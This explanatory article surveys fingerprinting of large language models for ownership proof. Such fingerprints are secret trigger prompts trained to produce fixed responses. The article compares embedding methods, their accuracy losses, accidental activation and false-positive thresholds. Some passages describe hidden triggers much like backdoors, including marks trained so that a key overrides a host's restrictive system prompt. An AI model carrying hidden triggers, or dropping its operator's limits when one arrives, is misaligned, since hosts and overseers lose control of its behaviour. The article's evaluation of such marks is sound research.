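# How much accuracy and safety a model may lose when an ownership mark is embedded

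## What an ownership mark is and what it can damage

An ownership mark is a signal that a developer places in an AI model to prove later where a copy came from. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots, the usual kind is the fingerprint. This is a set of secret prompts, called keys, each paired with a response that the developer has trained the model to give. A copy of the model keeps the trained responses, so the owner can send the keys to a suspicious service and check whether its answers match.

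Training on these pairs changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and can also affect how the model responds to inputs other than the keys. A marked model might answer ordinary questions less accurately, refuse dangerous requests less reliably, or be more vulnerable to inputs that an attacker has altered. Papers on fingerprinting use "harmlessness" to mean that the mark leaves the model's performance intact, so a paper can call a mark harmless without testing safety.

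### How an owner recognises a copy

In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), an early method for generative models, the key is a string of seemingly random characters followed by the word FINGERPRINT. The characters are drawn from classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and arbitrary entries in the model's vocabulary. The response is ハリネズミ, Japanese for "hedgehog". Ordinary users are very unlikely to type such a key, and an unmarked model is very unlikely to give this response to it. In most experiments, each model received ten keys, all with the same response.

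Owners test a suspect model by querying it because they often have no other access. According to *From Construction to Injection* (2025), infringers tend to expose only an API, an interface that takes prompts and returns text. Even an owner who has the suspect's weights can reach the wrong conclusion by comparing them directly with the original's. *Instructional Fingerprinting* measured the average distance between the weights of Meta's Llama 2 7B and those of fourteen other models. The three unrelated models were at distances of 115 to 145. The eleven models derived from Llama 2 7B ranged from 0.7 to 189, so one of them was farther away than any of the unrelated models.

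A host who expects gibberish keys can filter them out before they reach the model, so Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) use keys in plain English in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*. One key is "Proteins are the building blocks of life, and they play a vital role", and the trained continuation starts "as enzymes in the body". This continuation is sensible, but it is not the unmarked model's most probable one.

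The basic score is the fingerprint success rate, which is the share of keys that produce the expected response. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) still uses it to measure detection for all five rival methods in its comparison. The definition of a match varies, however. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, require the output to begin with the exact response, which may be several tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Nasery and colleagues check only whether the model's most probable next token is correct. The same rate in two papers may therefore describe marks that differ in quality.

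Persistence is the share of fingerprints that survive later changes to the model, especially fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. Nasery and colleagues embedded 1,024 fingerprints in Llama-3.1-8B, then fine-tuned the model on Alpaca, a common dataset of instructions and answers. With their preferred configuration, 77 percent of the fingerprints still worked.

To turn a score into a claim of ownership, the owner needs a decision threshold, the number or share of keys that must match. With ten keys, *Instructional Fingerprinting* normally demands all ten and Russinovich and colleagues demand two. The difference is large in practice. In one variant of the hedgehog mark that works through an API, an average of 44 percent of the fingerprints in the first LLaMA 7B survived fine-tuning. A rule of ten out of ten would reject those copies, while a rule of two out of ten would probably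 catch most of them. The lower threshold also makes it easier to accuse an unrelated model, and how much easier depends on how often such models hit the response by chance. The strength of a mark takes all of this together: how reliably it identifies the model, given the number of keys, their success rate and the chance of a false match. (Russinovich and colleagues use "fingerprint strength" more narrowly, for the probability that the model assigns to the expected response.)

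### Two disputed models from 2024

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, give two cases to explain why owners want marks at all. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, a public repository. It drew attention fast, because early community tests put it level with or above the best open model of the French company Mistral, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that the model was his company's. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* carries his explanation: an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old model. (A quantised model stores its weights at lower precision to save memory.)

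An owner in Mistral's position wants to know whether the model is its own and which customer leaked it. A mark shared by all copies can establish only ownership. To identify the customer, Nasery and colleagues propose giving each host's copy a different set of fingerprints. This requires more fingerprints overall, and hosts could compare their copies to evade the keys on which they differ.

The other case involved no deliberate mark. Llama3-V, an image and text model that two Stanford students had worked on, turned out to share its structure and much of its code with MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from the Chinese firm ModelBest and Tsinghua University. ModelBest also had stronger evidence than similar code, which can have innocent explanations. Its own model could read ancient characters from China's Warring States period, using data that the research team had scanned and annotated by hand over several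 months and had not published. Llama3-V could read the characters too, and it made the same mistakes, according to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024). The students conceded that the architecture was "very similar" and apologised, according to South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model*. They also withdrew the model.

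### Fingerprints, intrinsic fingerprints and output watermarks

The ancient characters worked as an intrinsic fingerprint, a trait the model already has that lets its owner identify it without changing the weights. ModelBest had one by luck, but researchers also look for such traits on purpose. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) describes two existing methods. HuRef derives an identifier from stable features of the weights, and REEF compares the internal representations of two models. Neither works against a service that returns only text, so the paper's own method tries to verify suspect models from their text answers alone. An intrinsic fingerprint cannot damage the model because it requires no retraining, so it is the obvious alternative when a trained mark does too much damage.

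An output watermark is a statistical pattern in the text that a model generates. The developer usually creates it by slightly shifting the probabilities with which the model picks its words, and a checker who has the secret key can detect it from the text alone. The watermark helps to show whether a given text came from a given model, whereas a fingerprint helps to show whether one model descends from another.

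The literature uses "fingerprint" and "watermark" inconsistently. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* that the same mechanism, a secret trigger with a trained response, is called "instructional fingerprinting" in one paper and "backdoor watermarking" in another. They propose using "fingerprint" only for traits that nobody embedded and "watermark" only for signals that somebody did. A year earlier, Xu and colleagues had used "model fingerprinting" for both and divided it into intrinsic and invasive kinds. The hedgehog is therefore a watermark under the first scheme and an invasive fingerprint under the second. Mensch's "watermarked" could, on its own, refer to several techniques. For anyone who has to approve a marked model, it is more useful to ask whether someone changed the weights to embed the mark than to rely on the label.

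### Two meanings of robustness

"Robustness" causes similar trouble, because in these papers it nearly always describes the mark. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) defines it as continued detection despite certain changes to the weights, to how a query reaches the model, or to how the model samples its output, and notes that others call this persistence. Russinovich and colleagues use "persistence" for the mark's survival under changed conditions of use, such as a filter on the output, and "robustness" for its survival under changes to the model itself.

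Some papers use "robustness" to mean resistance to guessing. *iSeal* (2025), a method that encrypts its keys, tests this by trying guessed keys on marked models. *Instructional Fingerprinting* likewise requires a marked model to distinguish its key from similar strings. One marked Llama 2 13B did this poorly after a round of fine-tuning, giving the secret response to 35.7 percent of similar strings but to none of the normal inputs.

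Adversarial robustness is the marked model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone alters the inputs to mislead it, for instance by changing a few pixels of a photograph so that a classifier names the wrong object. A mark can survive every attack on it even if the model that carries it has become easier to fool. The word "adversarial" does not always refer to the model's robustness, since the 2025 title quoted above applies it to fingerprints facing a malicious host.

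Making the mark more robust may also change how the model behaves. Russinovich and colleagues ran the public code of Nasery and colleagues on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Every fingerprint worked when the system prompt, the standing instruction that a host puts before each conversation, was simply to be helpful. Fewer than 10 percent worked when the prompt set a style, such as talking like a pirate. A setting in the code raised that figure to about 90 percent, but the model then no longer followed its system prompt reliably on ordinary questions. Russinovich and colleagues developed a competing method and gave no figure for this loss, so their observation is mainly a reason to test for the effect.

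### What "harmless" covers

Elsewhere in AI, a "harmless" model usually means one that refuses to help people do harm. The fingerprinting papers instead test harmlessness with general benchmarks. *Instructional Fingerprinting* uses 24 tasks, including commonsense reasoning, reading comprehension and MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. *iSeal* reports scores on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding problems. Nasery and colleagues average six benchmarks, including school mathematics and TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common human falsehoods. TruthfulQA comes closest to testing conduct, but none of these benchmarks measures how often a model refuses dangerous requests.

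Xu and colleagues set a stricter standard in their survey. Text quality must stay essentially the same, and the performance gap must be statistically negligible across a diverse set of tasks. They add that the two conditions together protect the model's reliability and fairness, but none of the benchmarks they recommend tests fairness or refusals. Those benchmarks cover reasoning, science, translation, code and following instructions.

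### Three losses and who bears them

Accuracy is the loss that researchers routinely measure. Fingerprint training pushes a model towards responses that it would otherwise almost never give. In an older design, the model learns to respond to a sentence about proteins with a remark about Le Corbusier's architecture. Nasery and colleagues suspect that test scores fall because learning such a pairing requires a large change to the model. The loss first affects customers, who get worse answers, and later the owner, through lower benchmark rankings and sales.

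Safe behaviour means refusing dangerous requests and keeping to the limits that a host sets. A mark could plausibly erode it. Russinovich and colleagues train their models to override the system prompt whenever a key arrives. One of their test prompts tells the model to refuse every question that is not about the weather, and for the fingerprint to work, the model must answer the key anyway. If that disobedience spread beyond the keys, the host's restrictions would weaken. Their results suggest that it mostly does not spread. Fingerprint responses leaked into other questions in fewer than 1 percent of cases, and the scores of the three instruction-tuned models in the study changed by less than 1.5 percent in either direction on a test of instruction following. Neither figure measures refusals of dangerous requests, however. If those refusals weakened, much of the harm would fall on people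 who never used the model but were harmed by someone who did. Nasery and colleagues describe a market of owners, hosts and users, which leaves out these third parties.

A loss of adversarial robustness hurts customers who use a model where others have a motive to fool it, such as in a content filter or an identity check. It also hurts third parties whose safety depends on the model's output.

The owner thus gets most of the benefit of a mark but bears only part of the harm. The harm the owner is most likely to notice is a loss of accuracy, which is also what the papers test.

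Anyone who embeds a mark should therefore choose the method first, because it largely determines how much damage each fingerprint does. The strength comes next, since a stronger mark often needs more keys and the model must memorise every key. Only then can the owner measure each loss against a control model, which is either the unmarked original or a model that went through the same training without the fingerprints. The second kind of control separates the effect of the mark from the effect of further training. Finally, the owner compares the losses with the acceptance margin, the largest loss they will tolerate, and decides whether to release the model. The owner has to fix that margin before the first test so that the results can't influence it. Someone asked to approve a model that another team has marked starts at the measuring stage, and needs that team's record of the method and the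 number of keys to know what to test.

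## Choosing how the mark is embedded

Methods of embedding a trained mark differ mainly in how well they keep the new responses from affecting the model's other behavior. The hedgehog mark needs only ten pairs, and training it into a model with 13 billion parameters takes less than a minute on one graphics processor. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* reports that the simplest form of this training still caused a severe drop in test scores. Several later methods have reported average losses of less than one percentage point, at least on the tests their inventors chose.

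### Why ten odd pairs can damage a whole model

Training a language model means lowering its loss. For each token in the training text, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. A token with a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and a token with a probability of one in a million has a loss of 13.8.

Training a model to output an improbable token also changes the weights more. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability p, the derivative of the loss with respect to its score is p − 1. The size of this derivative is 0.1 when p is 0.9 and almost 1 when p is one in a million. It stays close to 1 until the model starts to give the token a substantial probability, so training takes repeated large steps in the same direction.

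Those steps change weights that the model also uses for everything else. An update that makes "hedgehog" more likely after a string of Pokémon names can also shift the probabilities in an answer about tax law. Ten pairs with the same response also do little to teach the model when not to give that response, because a model that answered "hedgehog" to every prompt would fit all ten.

*Instructional Fingerprinting* adds five ordinary instructions with standard answers for each fingerprint pair, which makes 60 training samples in all. Training on the ordinary samples penalises the model for answering normal questions strangely. The paper uses this five-to-one ratio throughout but says it may not be the best one.

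This account of the damage is partly conjecture. The paper reports test scores and gives a large shift in the weights as the likely cause, but it does not trace particular wrong answers back to that shift.

### Three ways to train the hedgehog mark

The main experiment covered eleven models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, including both sizes of Llama and Llama 2, Mistral 7B and mT5. Each model received the ten pairs in three ways. The paper then compared ten of the marked models (all but mT5) with their originals on SuperGLUE, with no worked examples in the prompt. The scores appear only in a chart, so the comparison gives a ranking but not exact losses.

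Full fine-tuning can change every weight. The models memorised the pairs well, but their SuperGLUE scores fell sharply. The paper attributes the drop to overfitting on nonsensical inputs and outputs.

Embedding-only training was meant to limit the damage by freezing everything except the embedding layer, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers before the rest of the model processes it. The models memorised fewer pairs than under full fine-tuning and lost even more on SuperGLUE, probably because only the embeddings could change to memorise the pairs, so they changed more. The number of weights a method changes is therefore a poor guide to how much it harms the model.

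The adapter variant also trains the embeddings, but together with a small added module, the adapter. The adapter takes a token's embedding e and returns e + eAB, where A and B are two narrow matrices learned in training. Much of the memorising happens in the adapter, so the embeddings need to change very little. The owner then removes the adapter, keeps it secret and publishes the rest of the model. This variant's SuperGLUE scores fell very little.

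The paper does report results for the adapter variant on the wider set of 24 tasks, for ten models given zero, one and five worked examples in the prompt. No model's average changed by more than 0.24 points. For both Llama 2 models and Vicuna 7B, every score was the same to two decimal places before and after marking. The released weights of those three models had changed too little to affect these scores.

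This is because the published model contains only part of the mark. Without the adapter, none of the eleven published models gave the hedgehog response to its own keys. To check a suspect model, the owner takes its embeddings, attaches the secret adapter and uses the originally published weights for everything else. The check requires access to the suspect's weights, so it can't be used on a service that returns only text. Mistral could have tried it on miqu-1-70b, which was on a public repository.

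The adapter mark also survived best. After further training on ordinary instruction or conversation data, all the adapter fingerprints still worked on all eleven models. Of the fingerprints embedded by full fine-tuning, 78 percent still worked on mT5 and 32 to 44 percent on the other ten models. Full fine-tuning also reduced accuracy more in this experiment, so a mark that lowers accuracy is not necessarily more durable.

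### Training on the response alone

Since many owners can query a suspect model only through an API, *Instructional Fingerprinting* returned to full fine-tuning and found two changes that made it less damaging.

The original version trained the model to predict the whole sample, including the key. It raised p(x, y), the joint probability of key x and response y. The probability of the key is the product p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on, with one factor for each token. Because the key is a random string, most of the training signal pushed the model to learn noise. The gentler version raises only p(y | x), the probability of the response given the key. The model still reads the key, but the key's tokens no longer count towards the loss.

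This change also made the mark more persistent. The paper's explanation is that the opening tokens of a key appear in other text more often than the complete key does, so later training is more likely to overwrite what the model learned about the opening than its response to the complete key.

The other change was to the wording around the key. In the simple template, the response follows the bare key. The dialogue template puts the same random string into a conversation in which a user asks the assistant to decrypt a message and hints that it is a fingerprint. The assistant replies that, based on its fingerprint, the message is ハリネズミ. This context makes the response much more predictable. Training with the simple template often started at a loss above 3, and with the dialogue template at around 1. As per-token averages, losses of 3 and 1 correspond to probabilities of about 5 percent and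 37 percent, so the model had much less to learn with the dialogue template.

The evidence for each individual change is thin because the paper compared the versions on only one model, Llama 2 7B, and measured harm with only one benchmark, HellaSwag, in which a model picks the sensible continuation of a passage. The dialogue version also took its ordinary samples from a different dataset, so the template may not account for all of the improvement.

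The combined version was tested more fully, on four models and the 24 tasks. The average score rose in all twelve comparisons, by 0.02 to 1.59 points. After fine-tuning on three datasets, all the fingerprints survived in eleven of the twelve resulting models, and 75 percent survived in the twelfth.

A fingerprint has no obvious way to improve a model's reading comprehension. The paper suggests that the ordinary samples improved the model's ability to follow instructions, which is plausible because all four models were base models with no such training. The reported gain therefore combines the effect of the mark with the effect of 50 useful training samples. The paper does not include a control model trained on those samples alone, which would have separated the two effects. The averages also hide large changes on individual tests. With five worked examples, Llama 2 7B gained 10.6 points on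 WSC, a test of what pronouns refer to, and lost 6.4 on MultiRC, a reading test.

*PREE* (Yue, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, less favourable replication. It retrained the dialogue version with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Over 19 tasks, the average score fell by 0.2 points on Llama-3-8B and by 1.0 on Qwen2.5-7B. The Qwen model lost 7.2 points on one version of LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The replication does not refute the original figures, because it used newer models and a different form of training and served as a baseline for a competing method, but it shows that those figures may not carry over to another model.

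### Chain & Hash and the KL penalty

The ordinary samples in the hedgehog method train the model to give standard answers from a public dataset, which may differ from its previous answers. Chain & Hash, the method of Russinovich and colleagues, instead trains the model to keep its previous behaviour.

The method starts with a set of questions, usually ten, which are either strings of ten random tokens or natural questions on rare subjects. The owner also fixes a list of 256 possible responses, mostly everyday phrases such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". The owner then hashes each question together with the complete lists of questions and responses, using a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into an unpredictable but repeatable string of bits. The last byte of the result determines which response goes with that question. The owner cannot pick the pairs freely, so it is very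 hard to invent a set afterwards that matches someone else's model.

The hash also prevents the owner from choosing a response that suits the question. Before training, the models gave the assigned responses probabilities between about one in 2,000 and one in 80 million. Training on such pairs should be damaging, according to the reasoning about loss and weight changes.

To contain the damage, training minimises a sum of two terms:

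L = L_fp + λ · L_KL

L_fp is the usual loss on the fingerprint responses. L_KL is a penalty for behaving differently from the original model on other prompts, and λ sets its weight, which is 1 here. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · ln(P(t) / Q(t))

The sum runs over the possible next tokens t. Suppose the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the marked model gives them the same probabilities, the divergence is zero. If it gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.23, although the same token is still the more likely one in both models. The penalty can therefore increase as the model's behaviour drifts, before any answer changes.

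Chain & Hash computes the penalty on the original model's own replies, using only the top five tokens at each position. Some of the prompts for these replies are similar to the fingerprint questions, such as one about Jupiter's weather when the fingerprint question is about Jupiter's atmosphere, and others are unrelated. Training stops once every fingerprint reaches a probability of at least 90 percent, to avoid changing the model more than necessary.

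Russinovich and colleagues marked each of four models three times, averaged the results and reported the change as a percentage of the original score. None of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's scores on the six benchmarks changed by more than 1 percent. The largest loss was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where Llama-3-8B's score fell by 6.2 percent when the mark used natural questions. Phi-3-Mini's score on the same test fell by about 3 percent with either kind of question.

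In these results, less probable responses did not consistently cause more harm. Llama-3-8B with natural questions had the most probable responses before training and the largest loss, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct with random questions had the least probable responses and lost almost nothing. GSM8K scores were also lower with natural questions than with random ones in all four models, though the difference was small in three of them. This may be because natural questions resemble ordinary prompts, so changing the answers to them more easily affects the model's other answers. An owner who chooses natural questions because hosts can't easily filter them should check the model's mathematics with particular care.

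The base model Llama-3-8B also improved by 46.7 percent on IFEval, a test of following instructions, when its keys were random. The likely cause, according to the paper, is exposure to varied prompts during training, since Chain & Hash presents a base model's keys in the prompt templates of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi-3. Russinovich and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with LoRA adapters, the small add-on matrices that a company might train for a medical chatbot. In every configuration, marked adapters did less than 2 percent worse than unmarked ones trained for the same purpose. This figure measures loss on evaluation data rather than the share of correct answers.

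On eight processors, marking with this extra care took about 8 minutes for Llama-3-8B and between 71 minutes and 10 hours for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with random questions.

Yue and colleagues also tested Chain & Hash and found an average loss of 0.4 points on Llama-3-8B. On Qwen2.5-7B, none of the fingerprints worked, and the marked model answered some keys by repeating a meaningless token. But in the two failures they show, the expected responses are special symbols, which are much stranger than the everyday phrases in the published method. The failure is therefore better evidence against using odd responses than against Chain & Hash.

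### Editing a few layers instead of retraining

Knowledge editing comes from research on correcting single facts in a model, such as the name of a head of state. It calculates a change to a few chosen layers that should alter one answer and leave the others unchanged.

The usual approach treats part of a layer as a lookup table. A weight matrix W receives a vector k, which represents the subject of the prompt, and returns a vector v, which carries what the model knows about it. Let K₁ and V₁ hold the vectors for the new facts, and K₀ and V₀ those for existing knowledge. The editor looks for a change Δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

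‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

The first term is small when the layer returns the new facts correctly, and the second is small when it still returns the old ones. AlphaEdit also projects the change onto directions that have no effect on K₀, which represents the old knowledge, so the layer's output for that knowledge stays exactly the same. Nobody can list everything a model knows, so K₀ has to be estimated from a sample, and the protection covers only the knowledge in that sample. Yue and colleagues used 10,000 facts from Wikipedia.

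Their method, PREE, plants false facts that appear only in a particular context. They prefixed each of 100 instructions about places with a reference to an invented authority, such as a map collection of the Templar Order. The model should answer "Virendale", a place that does not exist, when the prefix is present, and still give the true answer when it is absent. The editing took about 43 minutes on one processor.

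The mark worked for 92 percent of the keys on Llama-3-8B and 98 percent on Qwen2.5-7B. Over the 19 tasks, the Llama average went from 57.32 to 57.30 and the Qwen average from 62.75 to 62.92. The largest drop on any single task was 2.2 points, on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. After fine-tuning on four datasets of different sizes, Qwen kept at least 97 percent of the fingerprints, while Llama kept 51 to 64 percent.

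Yue and colleagues also report that PREE altered 3 percent of the parameters, compared with 80 percent for the two fine-tuning methods. But the chart behind this claim shows only the model's internal representations of the fingerprint prompts, not how much those of ordinary prompts changed, so the benchmark scores are better evidence of harmlessness.

*From Construction to Injection* combines editing with a code-mixing fingerprint, a key made by translating the words of a short English phrase into different languages. For example, "unique identifier" becomes a Chinese word followed by a Russian word in capitals. Few users would type that, but the model can still interpret it, so an automatic filter is less likely to flag it than a random string.

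The editing method, MCEdit, accepts any of five responses to each key, such as the names of five language models for the key "unique identifier". If later changes to the model suppress one response, another can take its place. A further term in the loss penalises the model only until the right token leads the strongest wrong one by a fixed margin, after which the term is zero and no longer affects the weights.

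The paper compared editing with LoRA on Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B, using four question-answering tests. LoRA reduced the average score by 6.1 points on Llama, 12.0 on Mistral and 14.5 on Qwen. Qwen's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from 80.2 to 49.3, about what random guessing would score. Only about 60 percent of the fingerprints embedded with LoRA worked.

MCEdit has two versions. One builds on AlphaEdit and changed the averages by between −0.2 and +0.3 points. The other trains a second network to generate the weight changes and changed them by between −0.7 and almost zero. Every fingerprint worked in both. The AlphaEdit version did slightly less harm, but its fingerprints were easier to remove, perhaps because AlphaEdit concentrates the mark in fewer weights. Across a range of later modifications to Qwen, it kept 76 percent of its fingerprints on average,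 while the other version kept 90 percent.

The paper's detailed scores show that RLEdit, the existing technique behind the second version of MCEdit, lowered Llama's accuracy by 2.1 points, although the paper's text gives the largest drop from editing as 0.18 points.

The LoRA figures are hard to reconcile with the other evidence. Yue and colleagues measured an average loss of at most 1 point when they embedded the hedgehog with LoRA, and *Instructional Fingerprinting* found that LoRA did less harm on HellaSwag than full fine-tuning. The experiments used different models, keys, ordinary samples and tests, and any of these differences could explain the gap. In the two more recent papers, the researchers were also comparing LoRA with their own method, so they had less reason to tune it well. An approver who knows only that a team used LoRA therefore knows little about the likely damage. The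 record should also include the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the ordinary samples.

### Responses to the wrong prompt

A mark can also do harm through accidental activation, which means it appears when nobody has sent a key. A customer who asks a real question could then receive the mark's reply, such as "hedgehog", instead of a correct answer. Average benchmark scores are unlikely to reveal this problem because benchmarks seldom contain anything that resembles a key.

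*Instructional Fingerprinting* tested its gentler full fine-tuning with near-miss keys, which are strings of the same kind as the real keys but with different contents. How often the Llama 2 models gave the secret response to these keys depended on the data used to fine-tune them after marking. After fine-tuning on Dolly, a set of 15,000 instructions, Llama 2 13B gave the secret response to 35.7 percent of the near-misses, the highest rate in the test, and Llama 2 7B to 19.6 percent. The rate for both was 0.9 percent after fine-tuning on ShareGPT conversations and zero after fine-tuning on a version of Alpaca. Mistral 7B and Amber 7B never gave the secret response to a near-miss, and no model gave it to a normal instruction.

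Few customers would type a string that close to the key. The greater danger is that someone trying to find the key needs only to come close. The results also mean that a clean test on the day of release is not enough, since later fine-tuning by someone else can make the model respond to near-misses. The adapter variant was safer in this respect. Its published models did not respond to near-misses, and with the secret adapter attached they responded to only 9.2 percent. The LoRA replication by Yue and colleagues responded to every near-miss, while PREE responded to none.

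A marked model can also produce its secret response without the secret prompt. In *Instructional Fingerprinting*, four marked models each generated 2,000 texts from an empty prompt. The secret response, the Japanese word for "hedgehog", appeared once, in a text by Llama 2 7B that explained the word. Russinovich and colleagues marked a model with the same method and found the response in three of 10,000 texts, and more often when the prompt was a single "#".

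Keys in plain English carry a different risk, because real users may type them. *From Construction to Injection* tested short keys in capitals, such as UNIQUE IDENTIFIER, embedded with three editing methods. When one of these keys followed an ordinary sentence, the models gave the secret response in 59 to 68 percent of cases. When the key was in lower case, as most people would write it, the rate was 5 to 6 percent. Keys in capitals at the start of the sentence triggered the response in at most 8 percent of cases.

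The models with code-mixed keys never responded in these tests, but the comparison is uneven because the test sentences contained the English phrases instead of the mixed-language keys. The result shows that a model with a code-mixed key does not respond to the English equivalent. The tests did not cover how the model reacts when the real key appears inside a longer text. The paper's case depends on the fair assumption that ordinary users will not write such a phrase.

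### Matching the method to the situation

The choice of method depends first on what access the owner expects to have to a suspect model. If the weights of a stolen copy are likely to appear in public, the adapter variant has the best record, with almost no measured loss and complete survival under fine-tuning. If the owner will have only an API, the candidates with small reported losses are Chain & Hash, knowledge editing and the gentler form of full fine-tuning. Chain & Hash offers the strongest protection against false claims and has been tested with difficult system prompts, but the marked model's accuracy in mathematics needs a close check. Knowledge editing has the smallest average losses among the methods that work through an API, although its persistence varies between models. The owner can also limit the damage by choosing the fingerprint responses carefully. Nasery and colleagues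 pick continuations that are already fairly probable under the model, which matters most when an owner needs many fingerprints.

The losses in the table come from different models and tests, so comparing them does not give a precise ranking of the methods. Changes are in percentage points unless otherwise noted.

| Method | Access needed to verify | Weights changed | Tests of accuracy | Reported change |
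|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedgehog, simple template, full fine-tuning | API | All | SuperGLUE | Severe loss, shown only in a chart |
| Hedgehog, embedding-only | API | Embedding layer | SuperGLUE | Larger loss than full fine-tuning, shown only in a chart |
| Hedgehog, adapter | Suspect's weights | Embedding layer; the owner keeps the adapter | SuperGLUE and 24 tasks | Averages on the 24 tasks between −0.24 and +0.24 |
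| Hedgehog, dialogue template, response only | API | All | 24 tasks | Averages between +0.02 and +1.59, with no control for the ordinary samples |
| Chain & Hash | API | All, or a LoRA adapter | Six benchmarks | Largest fall 6.2 percent of the original score, on GSM8K |
| LoRA with plain English keys | API | Small added matrices | Four question-answering tests, text prediction, open-ended answers | Question-answering averages between −14.5 and −6.1 |
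| PREE | API | A few edited layers | 19 tasks | Averages −0.02 and +0.17 |
| Code-mixing fingerprints with MCEdit | API | A few edited layers | Four question-answering tests, text prediction, open-ended answers | Question-answering averages between −0.7 and +0.3 |

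## Choosing how strong the mark must be

After choosing a method, the owner must decide how many fingerprints to embed and how many of them a suspect model must reproduce to count as a copy. Both depend on the purpose. Ten fingerprints may be enough for one dispute over one model, but tracing a leak among a hundred hosts, some of whom work together, can take thousands in each copy.

### How many matches prove ownership

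An unrelated model can give some of the expected responses by luck. Nasery and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance that it gives enough of them to pass the test:

FPR ≤ exp(−(2/M) · (m − M/k)²)

FPR is the false-positive rate, the probability that an unrelated model passes. M is the number of fingerprints the owner tests, m is the number that must match, and exp means e raised to the power in brackets. k is the number of candidate responses the owner draws up for each key. The owner picks one of them at random and keeps the choice secret, so an unrelated model hits the right candidate at most one time in k on average, and luck should produce no more than about M/k matches. The formula gives an upper limit on the chance of reaching m matches when m is above M/k. It follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability.

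Suppose the owner tests 32 fingerprints (M), each with three candidates (k), and requires 24 matches (m). Then M/k is 10.67, and m exceeds it by 13.33. Squaring 13.33 and multiplying by 2/32 gives 11.1, so the false-positive rate is at most e^−11.1, or about 1.5 in 100,000. This bound is cautious, since an exact calculation for 32 independent tries, each with a one-in-three chance, gives 0.17 in 100,000.

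Chain & Hash requires only two matches out of ten, yet Russinovich and colleagues calculate a false-positive rate of 4.48 in 100,000, not much higher than the limit for 24 out of 32. Their calculation takes the probability of no match and of exactly one match away from 1:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹

They set p, the chance that an unrelated model gives the expected response to one question, at one in 1,000. They based this on measurements of their four models, which gave the expected responses with average probabilities below that before marking. The figure of one in three from Nasery and colleagues is a worst case that holds for any model that has not learned the fingerprints. With p at one in three, the two-out-of-ten rule would lead to false accusations against 90 percent of unrelated models.

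A fairer comparison uses Chain & Hash's own worst case. Its hash picks each response from a list of 256, so 256 corresponds to k. With p at 1/256, the false-positive rate is about 67 in 100,000, fifteen times the published figure. An owner who wants to rely on the published figure should measure p on models other than the one being marked.

Real models seem to do much better than either worst case. Nasery and colleagues checked 1,024 of their fingerprints on several public models that did not carry them, and in most cases the expected response had a probability below 0.1. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) rebuilt Chain & Hash for three small models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families. The unmarked versions matched none of the ten responses, while the marked versions matched seven, nine and eight. This is reassuring, but thirty answers without a match rule out only a chance rate above roughly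 10 percent. The experiment also used a reconstructed response list, because the official release is incomplete.

The right threshold also depends on how many models the owner tests. At a false-positive rate of 4.48 in 100,000, testing a single suspect carries almost no risk of a false accusation, but testing 10,000 hosted models carries about a 36 percent chance of flagging at least one innocent one. Testing that many models therefore requires a stricter threshold or a second test with fresh keys.

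Repeated questioning raises the risk in the same way. Russinovich and colleagues report that most fine-tuned models needed only a few passes through the questions for a 99 percent chance of two different correct responses, but one needed 25 and another 270. If every answer from an unrelated model has a one-in-1,000 chance of matching, 25 passes raise the false-positive rate to about 2.4 percent, and 270 passes raise it to about 72 percent. The true rates are probably lower, since most of the measured probabilities were well below one in 1,000. Still, an owner who plans to ask repeatedly has to include the repeats when calculating the false-positive rate.

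The false-positive rate also determines how long a dishonest claimant must search. Russinovich and colleagues' rule requires only two matches out of ten, but their argument that nobody can forge a fingerprint without fine-tuning the model relies on the chance of guessing all ten hashed responses, which is one in 256¹⁰. At the published rate, about one set of questions in 22,000 would produce two matches on a model the claimant never marked, and someone with a downloaded copy could try that many. Depositing the questions and the response list with a trusted third party before the model's release would rule out such a search.

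### Copies that have lost part of the mark

The table shows how often several rules would flag an unrelated model and how often they would detect a copy that has lost some fingerprints. The last column assumes that keys survive independently, each with a 77 percent chance, the rate Nasery and colleagues found after fine-tuning on Alpaca. All the rates are calculated exactly from these assumptions.

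| Matches required | Chance of a lucky match per key | False positives per 100,000 unrelated models | Altered copies recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 4.5 | Over 99.9% |
| 2 of 10 | 1 in 256 | 67 | Over 99.9% |
| 10 of 10 | 1 in 3 | 1.7 | 7% |
| 24 of 32 | 1 in 3 | 0.17 | 69% |
| 41 of 64 | 1 in 3 | 0.05 | 99% |

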